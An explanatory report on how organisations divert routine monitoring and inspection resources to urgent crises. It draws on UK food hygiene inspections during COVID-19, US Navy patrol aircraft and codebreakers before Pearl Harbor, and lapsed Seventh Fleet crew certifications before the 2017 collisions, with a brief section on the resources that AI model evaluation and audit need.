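# Diversion of monitoring and oversight resources to urgent crises

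## What is diverted, and why oversight is easy to move

Many public bodies and companies employ people to look for trouble that nobody has reported. Inspectors visit restaurant kitchens that have drawn no complaints, and patrol aircraft search stretches of sea where no one expects to find anything. When an emergency comes, managers often move staff, equipment or money from this work to the emergency.

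Local councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland moved food hygiene officers to other work during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) supervises the councils' food work. Jennings (2021), an FSA director, reported in *Local Authority Recovery Plan Update* that councils had the equivalent of 1,408 full-time food hygiene officers in post on 31 March 2021. Of these, 754 were working on the pandemic or on other duties unconnected with food. Jennings also reported that councils had completed 27% of their planned hygiene checks over the year, down from 85.7% before the pandemic.

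### Terms

*Routine oversight* means scheduled watching, inspecting, testing or auditing that goes ahead whether or not anyone knows of a problem. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight, as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In "police patrol" oversight, a legislature goes looking for problems itself, at some cost. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to raise complaints. Routine oversight is a form of patrol. *Crisis work* is work on a visible problem that leaders think cannot wait, often prompted by an alarm. An organisation that stops patrolling can still respond to alarms. For example, most of the councils that could not keep up planned food sampling in 2021 told the FSA that they could still take samples for an investigation. But alarms are a poor way to catch slow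 or hidden problems, because nobody outside notices them in time to complain.

*Diversion* means moving staff, equipment, money or computing power from routine oversight to crisis work. *Suspension* means stopping routine oversight during a crisis without using its resources elsewhere. Both happened in food inspection, and the totals don't separate them. During the first lockdown, the Food Standards Agency let councils assess many businesses remotely, which also kept visitors out of the premises. *Local Authority Delivery and Performance* (Jennings, 2020), presented to the agency's Business Committee, reports that councils issued 358 hygiene ratings in April 2020, down from 12,394 in April 2019. Figures from Northern Ireland suggest that checks could fall sharply without much diversion. Only 7 of its 54 officers were on other duties at the end of March 2021, and in the previous August only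 one of the nine councils that responded had redeployed half its food team or more. Yet its councils completed only 34% of planned hygiene checks that year, compared with 28% in England, where more than half of officers were on other duties.

A *waiver* lets a required check lapse so that operations can continue. The FSA granted one when it used its legal powers to let councils depart from the inspection frequencies in their code of practice, and low-risk businesses could keep trading while their inspections were overdue. *Backfilling* is replacing the people or equipment that managers have moved. About half of the councils that the FSA contacted in autumn 2020 were struggling to recruit qualified staff, and those looking for contractors were competing for a small pool. *Slack* is capacity beyond what normal work needs, available for emergencies. The councils had almost none, since even before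 the pandemic they completed only 39.7% of planned food standards checks, which cover matters such as labelling and composition.

### Why overseers are easy to borrow

An emergency requires capable people within days, but recruiting them takes months. Inspectors are already employed and trained, and they hold whatever legal powers or security clearances their work requires. Many of their skills are also useful in a crisis. A food officer, for example, knows how to investigate an outbreak and get a reluctant business to comply with a rule. Food Safety News reported that five of seven English councils assessed by the Food Standards Agency in 2022 had assigned food-qualified officers to work on COVID-19 regulations and outbreaks.

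Equipment can be just as adaptable. The US Coast Guard uses the same fleet to patrol fishing grounds, rescue sailors and guard harbours. GAO, the audit office that serves the US Congress, reports in *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) that the service sent 11 ships, 24 boats, 2 aircraft and 1,195 people to the Persian Gulf for the war in Iraq. It had budgeted to use them on other programmes that year.

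The loss is also hard to see immediately. A manager who cancels inspections cannot tell which kitchens are dirty, and skipping a dirty one usually does no visible harm that day. The backlog builds up gradually. The number of food businesses in the three countries waiting for an inspection rose from 16,685 in March 2020 to 40,073 in September. It never grew by more than about 5,600 in a month, and would not have looked like an emergency comparable to the pandemic in any single week.

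Managers also learn which kind of work earns thanks. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied why most companies get so little from improvement programmes. They blamed the way a new programme interacts with the organisation around it far more than the technique itself. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, which quotes an interviewee saying the line in Repenning and Sterman's title, describes companies that reward people who resolve crises and overlook those who prevent them.

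Something similar happens in elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although it estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. The voters may be short-sighted, as the title suggests, but they may also be unable to tell whether preparedness spending did any good. A manager reading inspection reports that record no problems is in a similar position. Neither study is about inspectorates, so they support the point only by analogy.

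### The case for diversion

Diversion can still be the right decision. Suppose a routine visit has probability *p* of finding a serious problem, and that finding it now, instead of at the next visit, averts harm *h*. The visit is then worth about *p* × *h*, plus some amount *d* because businesses are more careful when they expect an inspector. If spending the same hours on the emergency would avert harm *g*, moving them is right whenever *g* is larger than *p* × *h* + *d*. In a pandemic *g* may be very large, and for many routine visits *p* is close to zero.

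Councils sort food premises into five risk categories, from A (highest) to E, and visit the riskier ones more often. The first three columns below come from Jennings, who used 2019/20 data to project the visits due in 2020/21. The last column is the number of visits multiplied by the share of premises below standard, meaning those that would earn a hygiene rating under 3.

| Risk category | Visits due | Premises below standard | Visits expected to find a below-standard business |
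|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,968 | 83% | about 2,500 |
| B | 19,272 | 36% | about 6,900 |
| C | 69,897 | 9% | about 6,300 |
| D | 95,797 | 2% | about 1,900 |
| E | 65,166 | 0% | close to none |

Cancelling every visit in categories D and E would free about 64% of the year's visits and lose about 11% of the expected findings. Categories A and B make up 9% of visits and more than half of the findings. The FSA followed this logic when it told councils to keep up urgent reactive work and visits to high-risk and non-compliant businesses, and to let planned visits at low-risk premises wait. Over 90% of the 57 councils it contacted that autumn said they were managing the core work. A six-month delay is a fairly small change for a category E business, which is due a visit about once every three years.

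A weakness of the arithmetic is that *p* comes from years in which inspectors were visiting, and some of the good behaviour in categories D and E may exist because of those visits. Jennings accepted this, and warned that postponing low-risk inspections for an extended period would shift businesses towards non-compliance. The case for diversion therefore weakens as an emergency goes on. Diversion can also continue after the reason for it has passed. Harrington, in *Delays in food hygiene inspections a 'serious public health issue'*, reported for the BBC that inspectors had not visited one in five restaurants and takeaways for more than two years. Environmental health teams attributed the gap to a recruitment crisis and the backlog from the pandemic. Some of those premises may have been low-risk and on a three-year cycle, and so not overdue.

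The alternative to borrowing staff is to keep a reserve, which costs money even in years without an emergency. To lend out 754 officers and still do all their normal work, the councils would have needed over 50% more officers than they employed. Few taxpayers would pay for that to prepare for an event as rare as a pandemic. A smaller reserve is easier to justify because delays grow steeply as a service nears full capacity. Queueing theory describes this relationship mathematically.

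### When a diversion is harmful

To call a diversion harmful, one has to show four things:

1. The resource moved.
2. Watching fell because it moved.
3. Overseers missed something they would otherwise have caught, or behaviour worsened among the people they oversee.
4. The loss was greater than what the crisis work gained.

Many accounts of diversion document changes in staff numbers and inspection counts, which agencies routinely record. They don't establish whether problems were missed, because there is no record of a problem that nobody found.

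Whether resources were diverted at all needs checking. US lawmakers asked whether the Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail, was losing its ability to pursue white-collar crime because inspectors had moved to immigration enforcement. The postal inspector general found that no resources had been diverted solely to immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Postal inspectors aren't being pulled away from mail crime investigations* (2026). Since January 2025, nine inspectors, under 1% of the force, had moved to a Homeland Security task force, and 39 had helped other agencies with investigations that had an immigration component, mostly by checking addresses. New white-collar cases rose from 693 in fiscal year 2024 to 1,100 in fiscal year 2025. The word "solely" allows for some shared work, but these figures suggest there was little of it.

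Diversion is harder to establish in the case of the Coast Guard after 11 September 2001. Its ships, boats and aircraft spent about 19,000 hours on port and coastal security before the attacks and nearly 255,000 in fiscal year 2003. New boats supplied part of the increase. Meanwhile, hours on domestic fisheries enforcement fell by 26% and hours on search and rescue by 22%. The rescue figure is doubtful evidence of diversion, because officials said that fewer distress calls had come in. The fisheries figure is better evidence, and because patrolling is a form of monitoring, fewer patrol hours almost automatically mean less oversight.

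The Coast Guard's measured results changed little between fiscal years 2001 and 2003. The share of fishermen it found obeying the rules fell from 98.6% to 97.1%, and the share of mariners in distress it saved rose from 84.2% to 87.7%. Officials credited better intelligence, new technology and closer work with other agencies. GAO found little data to support or refute this explanation, and concluded that the Coast Guard could not say with any assurance why results had stayed steady. The lost patrol hours may have been of low value, or the measures may have been poor.

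Some of the measures are suspect because, as GAO pointed out, they depend on the Coast Guard being present to see a violation. The Coast Guard detected 219 incursions by foreign fishing vessels in fiscal year 2001 and 153 in 2003, which counted as an improvement, but either less illegal fishing or fewer patrols could have produced that drop. The best evidence that something was missed does not depend on the amount of monitoring. Examples include hospital admissions and a comparison with a similar place that kept its inspectors.

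There is some evidence of this kind for food inspection. As officers returned, councils reported that businesses had become less compliant since reopening. The Food Standards Agency's *Local Authority Delivery* says this led to more complaints, longer visits and more enforcement action. Complaints are more useful here than inspection counts because they can come from customers as well as inspectors. Still, these are councils' impressions, with no comparison group, and hygiene might have declined in kitchens that had closed and reopened even if inspections had continued. There is no evidence here on the fourth point, which would require comparing the decline in hygiene with the infections that the same officers prevented by enforcing COVID-19 rules and dealing with outbreaks in care homes.

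### AI evaluation and audit

*AI evaluation* is structured testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. An audit is broader, with outsiders using non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and working practices against a standard. Most of this effort goes into *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. The companies that build them have internal testing teams. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm those teams' claims, add independent methods and bring in expertise they lack. Governments also have institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The remaining group is third-party evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,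 Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the US, regards them as crucial to trust in the technology. All of these testers need specialist staff, computing power for long test runs, access to the model (sometimes to a version with few safeguards) and time. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give evaluators all four, and the suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. The European Commission explains that this chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These resources are scarce even without an emergency. AISI noted in its account of a discussion on the subject that evaluators have limited money, people and time and must choose what to test. According to an AISI summary, France's institute advises them to begin by working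 out which results matter to a decision.

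## Patrol aircraft and codebreakers before Pearl Harbor, 1941

In 1941 the US Navy could find a Japanese fleet far from Hawaii mainly by sending out patrol aircraft or by intercepting and decoding Japanese naval radio messages. But by December, most of the patrol aircraft at Hawaii were training crews for an offensive, and most of the Navy's codebreakers were working on Japanese diplomatic messages.

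On Sunday 7 December, more than 300 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked the Hawaiian island of Oahu and the American fleet in its harbour. Congress's Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) counted 3,435 American casualties. The attackers destroyed or badly damaged 8 battleships, 3 light cruisers, 4 other vessels and 188 aircraft, and lost 29 aircraft. The Americans did not find the carriers even when the raiders flew back to them.

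### The decision not to search

Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet. The Army was originally responsible for protecting the fleet in port, but the Navy took over long-range searches under an agreement of April 1941. Its aircraft for these searches was the Catalina, a flying boat that could search out to 700 or 800 nautical miles, depending on the model.

On 31 March 1941, the two officers in charge of Hawaii's air defences, Major General Frederick Martin of the Army and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger of the Navy, described an attack much like the one that came. Their report, the Naval Base Defense Air Force and Hawaiian Air Force's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941), is usually called the Martin-Bellinger estimate. They thought the most likely and most dangerous threat to Oahu was an air attack from carriers less than 300 miles away, perhaps before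 any declaration of war. They wrote that a dawn attack had a high probability of complete surprise, whatever patrols the defenders flew.

Martin and Bellinger wanted daily patrols in every direction, but believed Hawaii had enough crews and equipment to sustain them for only a very short period. They therefore ruled out starting them unless intelligence showed that a raid was probable "within rather narrow time limits".

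On 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel a war warning. According to American Heritage, the message named the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula in south-east Asia and possibly Borneo as Japan's expected targets. The department also told him to deploy defensively in preparation for his tasks under the war plan. One of these was a raid on Japanese bases in the Marshall Islands soon after war began, for which he would need the patrol aircraft.

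*Reopen the Kimmel Case* (Gannon, 1994), a defence of the admiral based on the inquiry records, describes how Kimmel's staff weighed whether to fly daily searches. Captain Charles McMorris, the war plans officer, testified that the searches would have badly hurt training, since the patrol wings had to train men for new squadrons as well as their own. Searches would also have left many aircraft needing engine overhauls just when they were required for war, and there were so few aircraft that the flights would have been "largely token searches". Kimmel and Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who was responsible for ordering long-range patrols, decided to continue training until they had more aircraft or more information.

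In this report's terms, daily searches would have been routine oversight, and preparing for a war that might be days away was crisis work.

### How much of the ocean the aircraft could cover

The searches had to reach so far because carriers can travel a long way overnight. Martin and Bellinger credited seven of Japan's eight carriers with at least 25 knots, enough to cover 300 nautical miles in a 12-hour night. A carrier launching aircraft at dawn from 300 miles away could have been 600 miles away the previous dusk, so a patrol that turned back at 500 miles would have missed it.

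According to Gannon, one sweep of the full circle needed 84 aircraft, each flying for 16 hours. Each would have covered a wedge of about 4.3 degrees, some 60 nautical miles wide at 800 miles. The same aircraft and crews could not fly again the next day. Kimmel told the joint committee that a sustained search needed 250 aircraft, about three for every one in the air. Bellinger put the number at about 200.

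Kimmel and Bellinger both testified that 49 patrol aircraft were fit to fly. Bloch arrived at 36 by subtracting 24 aircraft at Midway Island and 12 under overhaul from a total of 72. But Patrol Wing Two (1941) listed one squadron at Midway, not two, and correcting for that raises Bloch's figure to 48. Time, reporting criticisms by Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, gave a total of 69, which may include aircraft that could not fly.

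The table divides these numbers by the requirement to show how wide an arc each fleet could have searched.

| Type of search | Aircraft needed for full circle | Arc with 49 aircraft | Arc with 69 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day only, every aircraft flying | 84 | 210° | 296° |
| Every day, using Bellinger's requirement | about 200 | 88° | 124° |
| Every day, using Kimmel's requirement | 250 | 71° | 99° |

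A sustained search could therefore have covered between a fifth and a third of the horizon. The Army's six working B-17 bombers might have added about 10 degrees. Spare parts were scarce and there were no spare crews, so Gannon thinks many Catalinas would have been out of action after a few days. The search would have had to last only ten days, but Kimmel could not have known that on 27 November.

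A partial search might have found the carriers, depending on which sector Kimmel chose. The attack came from due north. Bellinger's operations officer, Logan Ramsey, testified that the patrol wings considered the north-west the most likely approach, and that in drills they always gave the sector from north-west to north to the squadron that was most ready. A 71-degree arc running clockwise from north-west would have covered due north, but one centred on north-west would have stopped about 10 degrees short of it.

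Kimmel might well have searched in a direction other than north. Vice Admiral William Halsey, one of his senior commanders, and Edwin Layton, his intelligence officer, both expected any attack to come from the Marshall Islands, to the south-west. Kimmel thought that rough winter seas would keep a fleet away from the northern route. Gannon found that the words "north" and "north-west" do not appear in the Martin-Bellinger estimate, although the historian Gordon Prange wrote that it had identified those sectors as the most dangerous. Bellinger did tell the joint committee that they were the most vital, because the prevailing wind would let carriers recover their aircraft while withdrawing. Gannon found no record that he had told Kimmel this before the attack.

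Kimmel also objected that an enemy who learned the pattern of a partial search would go around it. His successor, Chester Nimitz, argued much the same a month after the attack. Changing the arc unpredictably from day to day would have partly met this objection. If its direction were chosen at random, an arc of 71 degrees would include due north about one day in five. At 25 knots the carriers needed only about a day to get from 800 miles out to 200, so Kimmel would probably have had one chance to see them.

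A one-in-five chance of finding six carriers the day before they attacked would have justified losing a good deal of training. But Kimmel also had to consider how likely the carriers were to come at all. McMorris thought there was no chance of a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor, and if he was right, the searches were worth almost nothing. The decision depended more on the estimate of the threat than on the number of aircraft.

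### The Army's radar

Radar could give a shorter warning. The Army ran its sets on Oahu from 4 a.m. to 7 a.m., the hours around dawn when Martin and Bellinger thought surprise most likely. On 7 December two operators were still watching a screen after the scheduled finish, and at 7:02, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, they began plotting unusual air activity approaching the island. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946) put the first contact at 130 miles. An officer assumed the aircraft were American and dismissed the report. The attack began 53 minutes after the first plot.

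Longer radar hours would not have been enough, because the radar did detect the raid and the Army did not act on what it showed. A Catalina crew's report of carriers the previous afternoon would have been much harder to explain away.

The Army also did not realize how little the Navy was searching. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) records that Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols. It was not, and nothing in the Army's daily routine would have revealed the mistake.

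### The codebreakers

OP-20-G, the Navy's codebreaking unit, was short of people long before 1941. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker 2013), a history published by the US National Security Agency, describes two decades of tight budgets and poor career prospects. Naval officers earned promotion at sea and regarded radio intelligence as a dead end. After a 1937 study of its readiness for war, OP-20-G proposed increasing its codebreakers to 43 worldwide, for all the foreign systems it studied. Its station in the Philippines typically had two codebreakers trained in Washington.

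The Japanese Navy's main operational code, which the Americans called JN-25, replaced words with groups of numbers and then enciphered those numbers. To read it, codebreakers had to work out what each group meant, one by one. According to Parker, thousands of intercepted JN-25 messages went unexploited because OP-20-G had too few staff for this work and had higher priorities.

The main priority was Purple, a cipher machine that Japan gave to its most important embassies in 1939. US Army codebreakers produced the first full translations in November 1940, but the machine's settings changed daily, and the Army and Navy shared the work of recovering them. As the need for current diplomatic messages became urgent, the War Department asked the Navy for more codebreakers and linguists. Most of the Navy's codebreaking effort went into recovering the settings and translating the messages. The British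 in London also received a Purple machine that the Americans had meant for Hawaii.

Navy policy also took OP-20-G's time away from JN-25. Until 1942, the codebreakers had to search foreign systems mainly for features that might improve American codes and treat the contents of the messages as secondary. Parker blames this policy and a reluctance to hire civilian trainees for delaying the training of enough specialists.

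Parker believes this allocation may have deprived the Navy of warning of the attack. Many of the naval messages intercepted between September and early December 1941 were not translated until 1945. In a foreword, the agency's historian Henry Schorreck wrote that the messages clearly showed the creation of a massive carrier strike force. Its main objective lay in the Pacific, far from Indochina or the Philippines. Parker argues that if the Navy had concentrated on this traffic, it would have had a much clearer picture of the Japanese build-up and "might have avoided the disaster".

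That possibility is very uncertain. The people who translated the messages in 1945 knew about the attack, so they could tell which ones mattered. In 1941, codebreakers would have had to recover enough of JN-25 to read the messages, find the important ones among thousands, and persuade a commander to act. Parker's account gives reason to doubt that they could have persuaded one. Navy analysts had learned a great deal about several Japanese fleets by studying patterns of radio traffic without reading the messages, but commanders treated their conclusions as little better than rumour. Decoded text would probably have been more convincing.

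The diplomatic work did produce useful intelligence, including Tokyo's deadlines for negotiations and Japanese orders to destroy codes, both signs that war was close. American codebreakers also read the "bomb plot" message, in which Tokyo asked its agents in Hawaii to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Washington never sent it to Kimmel. He testified that if it had, he would have set the war plan aside and begun a full search. He said this after the attack, when he had every reason to defend himself, but the request for the berths of individual ships did point to Hawaii, which the war warning did not. If Kimmel was right, the work that had drawn codebreakers away from JN-25 produced the most useful warning, but Washington failed to pass it on.

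### Shortage, diversion and misjudgement

The official inquiries disagreed about how much the shortage of aircraft excused. The Roberts Commission (1942) held that the shortage did not explain the failure to act with the means available. In 1944 a Navy Court of Inquiry cleared Kimmel, finding that he had decided against the searches after much deliberation, not omitted them through neglect. King and the Navy Secretary, James Forrestal, rejected that conclusion. King argued that Kimmel should at least have searched the more dangerous sectors, but did not say which ones. By Kimmel's account, King later admitted that he had not read the testimony.

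In his defence, Kimmel also told the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period* inquiry in 1944 that no intelligence had given him reason to expect an air attack on Hawaii. The board contrasted this with the Martin-Bellinger estimate, which had identified air attack as the primary threat. Kimmel also had specific information that should have worried him. On 2 December, as the Department of Defense's report notes, he learned that naval intelligence had lost track of several Japanese carriers, whose radio signals it had not detected for more than two weeks. With their location unknown, he had one less reason to think they were away from Hawaii.

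The joint committee's majority faulted the Hawaiian commands for failing to maintain effective reconnaissance, but concluded that they had made "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine). Two of the ten members, Senators Homer Ferguson and Owen Brewster, wrote a minority report that blamed Kimmel and Short but also put much of the responsibility on President Roosevelt and senior officials in Washington.

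Kimmel had 49 usable aircraft and needed at least 200, and no decision of his at Hawaii could have closed that gap. He kept the 49 for training and the war plan, which meant giving up a daily search of roughly 70 to 90 degrees. Only this part of the loss was diversion, and the term fits loosely because Kimmel declined to start a long-range search rather than cancelling one in progress, although his predecessor had flown patrols to the south-west. Misjudgement of the threat made the loss seem smaller than it was, and might also have sent a partial search in the wrong direction had he ordered one.

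The codebreakers are a clearer example of diversion, because the War Department asked for scarce specialists for urgent work while naval messages piled up unread. But a larger OP-20-G could have done both jobs.

Decisions in Washington also caused some of Hawaii's shortages. The Navy had promised Kimmel 100 new Catalinas that never arrived. According to the U.S. Navy history of the attack, the carriers *Lexington* and *Enterprise* were away delivering Marine aircraft, taken from Pearl Harbor's defences, to Midway and Wake Island, where the aircraft were to protect the route of bombers flying to the Philippines. American planners had put the Atlantic ahead of the Pacific from 1940. Parker suspects that this seriously harmed codebreaking in the Pacific, but found the effect virtually impossible to trace. Ferguson and Brewster held that the demands of the Atlantic did not excuse Washington's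 failure to send Hawaii the equipment its commanders had requested.

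## Lapsed crew certifications in the US Seventh Fleet, 2015 to 2017

The US Navy's Seventh Fleet operates in the western Pacific and relies heavily on ships based in Japan. Between 2015 and 2017 it kept those ships so busy that many crews missed the tests that check whether they can do their jobs safely. In the summer of 2017 two of its destroyers, the USS *Fitzgerald* and the USS *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died.

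The Navy used up the time that its crews in Japan needed for testing. There is no sign that it also moved their inspectors to other work, as commanders in Hawaii had done with patrol crews and codebreakers in 1941.

### What a certification involves

A crew earns a separate certification for each kind of work it may have to do, such as seamanship, navigation or air warfare. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), an internal inquiry into that year's accidents, describes the procedure. The Afloat Training Group, which trains and assesses crews for the commander of the surface fleet, first checks that the ship's equipment works. It then teaches the crew the core skills, has them practise, and finally holds a formal test. A crew must recover a person who has fallen overboard and moor the ship to a buoy to pass in seamanship, and anchor at a precise spot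 to pass in navigation. The headquarters directly above the ship also carries out a "check ride", usually during sea trials after major maintenance.

Certification is therefore training as well as inspection, and a crew that misses it loses practice as well as a check on its skills.

*Navy Readiness*, Pendleton's (2017) testimony to the Senate for GAO, compared the planned schedules of ships based in the United States and Japan. US-based ships follow a 36-month cycle. Their certifications lapse when they enter major maintenance, and the crews earn them again before deploying. In Japan the cycle was 24 months, and the Navy treated a ship as ready for missions whenever it was out of major maintenance.

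| Planned use of time, cruisers and destroyers | Based in the US | Based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Ready to deploy if needed | 36% | 0% |

Crews in Japan had to train while on missions or in the short gaps between them. Navy personnel called this "train on the margins".

### How demand used up the margins

The Navy shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017 but kept about 100 deployed throughout that period. It got more from the smaller fleet partly by basing more ships overseas, doubling the number from 20 in 2006 to 40 in 2017. These ships spend more time deployed than ships based at home, mainly because, according to Pendleton, the Navy gives them less time for training and maintenance.

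When GAO raised this risk in 2015, the Defense Department replied that the Navy was "well aware" of it and had accepted it to provide more ships where commanders wanted them, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO Criticizes US Navy Training Policies*.

Demand for the Seventh Fleet's ships then rose further, as they were needed for missile defence, exercises and maintaining an American presence in the region. Its cruisers and destroyers spent an average of 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. Fleet headquarters increasingly assigned missions at short notice and held no scheduling conferences after November 2016. Requests came from several sources, and the U.S. Navy reviewers found that nobody ranked them properly, so "every task was a priority". The repair yard at Yokosuka had more work than it could finish on time, and long overhauls took up days that crews might have used for training.

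Commanders kept receiving missions, and each one seemed more pressing than a test the crew could take later. This was crisis work only in a loose sense, because there was no single emergency whose end would free up the crews' time.

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2017), in the version given as testimony to the House on 7 September, reported that 37% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7% in January 2015. Over two-thirds of the expired certifications, or about a quarter of all the crews' certifications, had been out of date for five months or more. Lapses that long are hard to explain by a test slipping a few weeks.

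Most of the decline seems to have happened by 2016. According to Navy figures, the share of certifications that crews in Japan had completed fell from 93% in 2014 to 62% in 2016. If the Navy and GAO counted in roughly the same way, the share was already about as low in 2016 as in June 2017, and it hardly improved after the first accident of 2017, when the cruiser USS *Antietam* damaged its propellers on the bottom of Tokyo Bay in January.

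In May 2015, GAO recommended a sustainable schedule for ships based overseas. The Defense Department agreed, and said later that year that it had drawn one up. In August 2017, the new schedule for cruisers and destroyers in Japan was still under review, and no ship was using it.

### The paperwork that let ships sail

The Navy had a procedure for ships that could not renew a certification in time. It centred on a document called a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, and it was supposed to work as follows:

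1. A certification expires. The crew cannot renew it soon, because a mission has taken the time or because the ship has a problem with equipment, training or staffing.
2. The ship's captain writes a plan. It gives the reason for the lapse, the risks of operating without the certification, measures to reduce those risks and a way to get recertified. The measures might include closer supervision or specialists borrowed from another ship.
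3. Headquarters judges whether the measures are adequate.
4. The operational commander decides whether to send the ship, knowing the risk.

The Navy intended conditional waivers for expired certifications to be rare. By 2017, nearly every ship in Japan had at least one expired certification and a plan to cover it.

The conditions had also become largely a formality. Almost all the plans from Yokosuka listed a lack of training time as the cause of the lapse and a later training date as the remedy. A later date did not make a ship safer in the meantime, and the date was unreliable because missions arrived at short notice. Headquarters accepted the plans anyway. The reviewers concluded that the procedure had become "an administrative acknowledgement" of the lapse, with no real evaluation of the risk. No independent body oversaw certification, and captains had to rely on whatever precautions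 they could devise.

Each safe return made the next exception easier to approve. According to the Comprehensive Review, the ships' good results before the accidents reinforced headquarters' trust in its earlier decisions. Those results were weak evidence that the decisions were sound, because serious accidents are uncommon even on badly prepared ships. If, for illustration, poor preparation tripled a ship's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3%, a group of 11 ships would still have a 72% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 90% at the lower rate. A commander could easily see several years without a serious accident and conclude that the tests had not been necessary.

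### Time taken from the people to be tested

Councils that moved food officers to pandemic work could try to hire replacements. More assessors would not have helped much in Japan, because the crews were at sea or their ships were in the repair yard. Outside testers of AI models can face a similar limit when a company moves a launch earlier.

The staffs that ran check rides had too few qualified people, and nothing required their senior navigation assessor to have trained on the particular equipment of the ship being assessed. The reviewers did not attribute these weaknesses to a transfer of staff.

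They also found that inspections took up a great deal of crews' time. A ship could receive as many as 238 separate inspection, certification and assistance visits in 36 months, or one every four or five days. Many duplicated each other, and the visits took time away from training. A commander could reasonably have complained of too much checking. The Navy could have cancelled some low-value visits to make room for the important tests, but which tests lapsed depended on which missions came up, not on the tests' value.

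### The two collisions

On the night of 17 June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* was crossing a busy shipping lane off Japan. The officers on the bridge failed to tell apart two vessels that were close together, and did not properly calculate how near they would pass. The sailors in the combat information center, who use radar and other sensors to track nearby ships, did not know that the container ship *ACX Crystal* was there. The *Fitzgerald* began to turn and speed up only about 30 seconds before the two ships collided, and seven of its sailors died.

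The *John S. McCain* was entering the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles. The crew accidentally transferred the steering to the second sailor's console as well. The helmsman thought that the steering had failed, although it was still working. The crew had also unlinked the throttles for the two propeller shafts without realizing it, so an order to slow down slowed only one of them and made the ship turn more sharply. It swung in front of the tanker *Alnic MC*, and ten sailors died in the collision.

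Three of the sailors on watch had come on temporary duty from the *Antietam*, which was under repair. The *McCain*'s crew had recorded two of them as qualified from the day they arrived, although neither had requalified on the new ship.

### How far the lapses were to blame

Accounts differ on which certifications the two ships lacked. According to GAO documents obtained by CNN and described in The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017), the *Fitzgerald* lacked all 10 warfare certifications and the *McCain* lacked 6 of 10. The Navy objected to these findings. Its own reviewers reported that these ships and the two others that had accidents in 2017 all held current navigation certifications. All four had let their surface warfare certification lapse, by between 9 and 17 months. Both accounts of the *Fitzgerald* can be right only if navigation was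 not one of the 10 warfare certifications.

The evidence from navigation certificates weakens the case that missed tests caused the collisions. The Afloat Training Group assessed the *Fitzgerald*'s navigation in February 2017, four months before the collision. Its assessors noted poor communication between the bridge and other parts of the ship in most of the exercises, but their summary did not mention the pattern. A crew could pass even if its bridge and combat information center worked badly together. The certification exercises also did not cover tracking and avoiding other vessels, which the *Fitzgerald*'s crew failed to do, or equipment failures on the bridge, which the *McCain*'s crew believed it was facing.

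The lapsed surface warfare test might have helped, because its harder exercises required some teamwork between the bridge and the combat information center, although it did not grade that teamwork. The U.S. Navy reviewers thought the lapse had removed a chance to make up for the weakness of the basic tests. The lost training probably mattered more than the lost inspections, since the crews in both collisions did not know their procedures or equipment well enough.

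The official inquiries differed on how much these failings mattered. The Comprehensive Review put the immediate blame on the crews: poor seamanship, weak teamwork and, on the *McCain*, sailors who did not know how to operate the steering controls. It placed lapsed certifications and empty mitigation plans in a second group of causes, with fatigue, overconfidence and badly integrated bridge equipment.

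The Strategic Readiness Review, a separate inquiry, concentrated on senior leaders. In a statement to Congress, the U.S. Navy (2018) said the review had concluded that leaders gradually accepted more risk and relaxed safety standards to meet operational and financial demands. The mitigation plans fit this description well, although the Navy's summary does not single them out. The review called the process "normalization of deviation", a phrase adapted from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* complained that such abstract language excused the leaders. The criticism is partly fair, because particular officers accepted each plan and sent each ship out.

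The US National Transportation Safety Board determined that the probable cause of the *McCain* collision was the Navy's lack of effective operational oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Oversight covers much more than certification, so this finding does not establish that up-to-date certifications would have prevented the collision.

The Navy gained about 500 ship-days a year by keeping each of 11 ships at sea for an additional 46 days, more than four extra ships would have provided at the 2015 pace. Some of the missions were strategically important, but the details are in a classified appendix to the Comprehensive Review, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they justified the risk. Whether or not they did, commanders who relied on the mitigation plans did not know how unprepared their ships were, so they could not have weighed the missions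 against the danger.

### Changes since 2017

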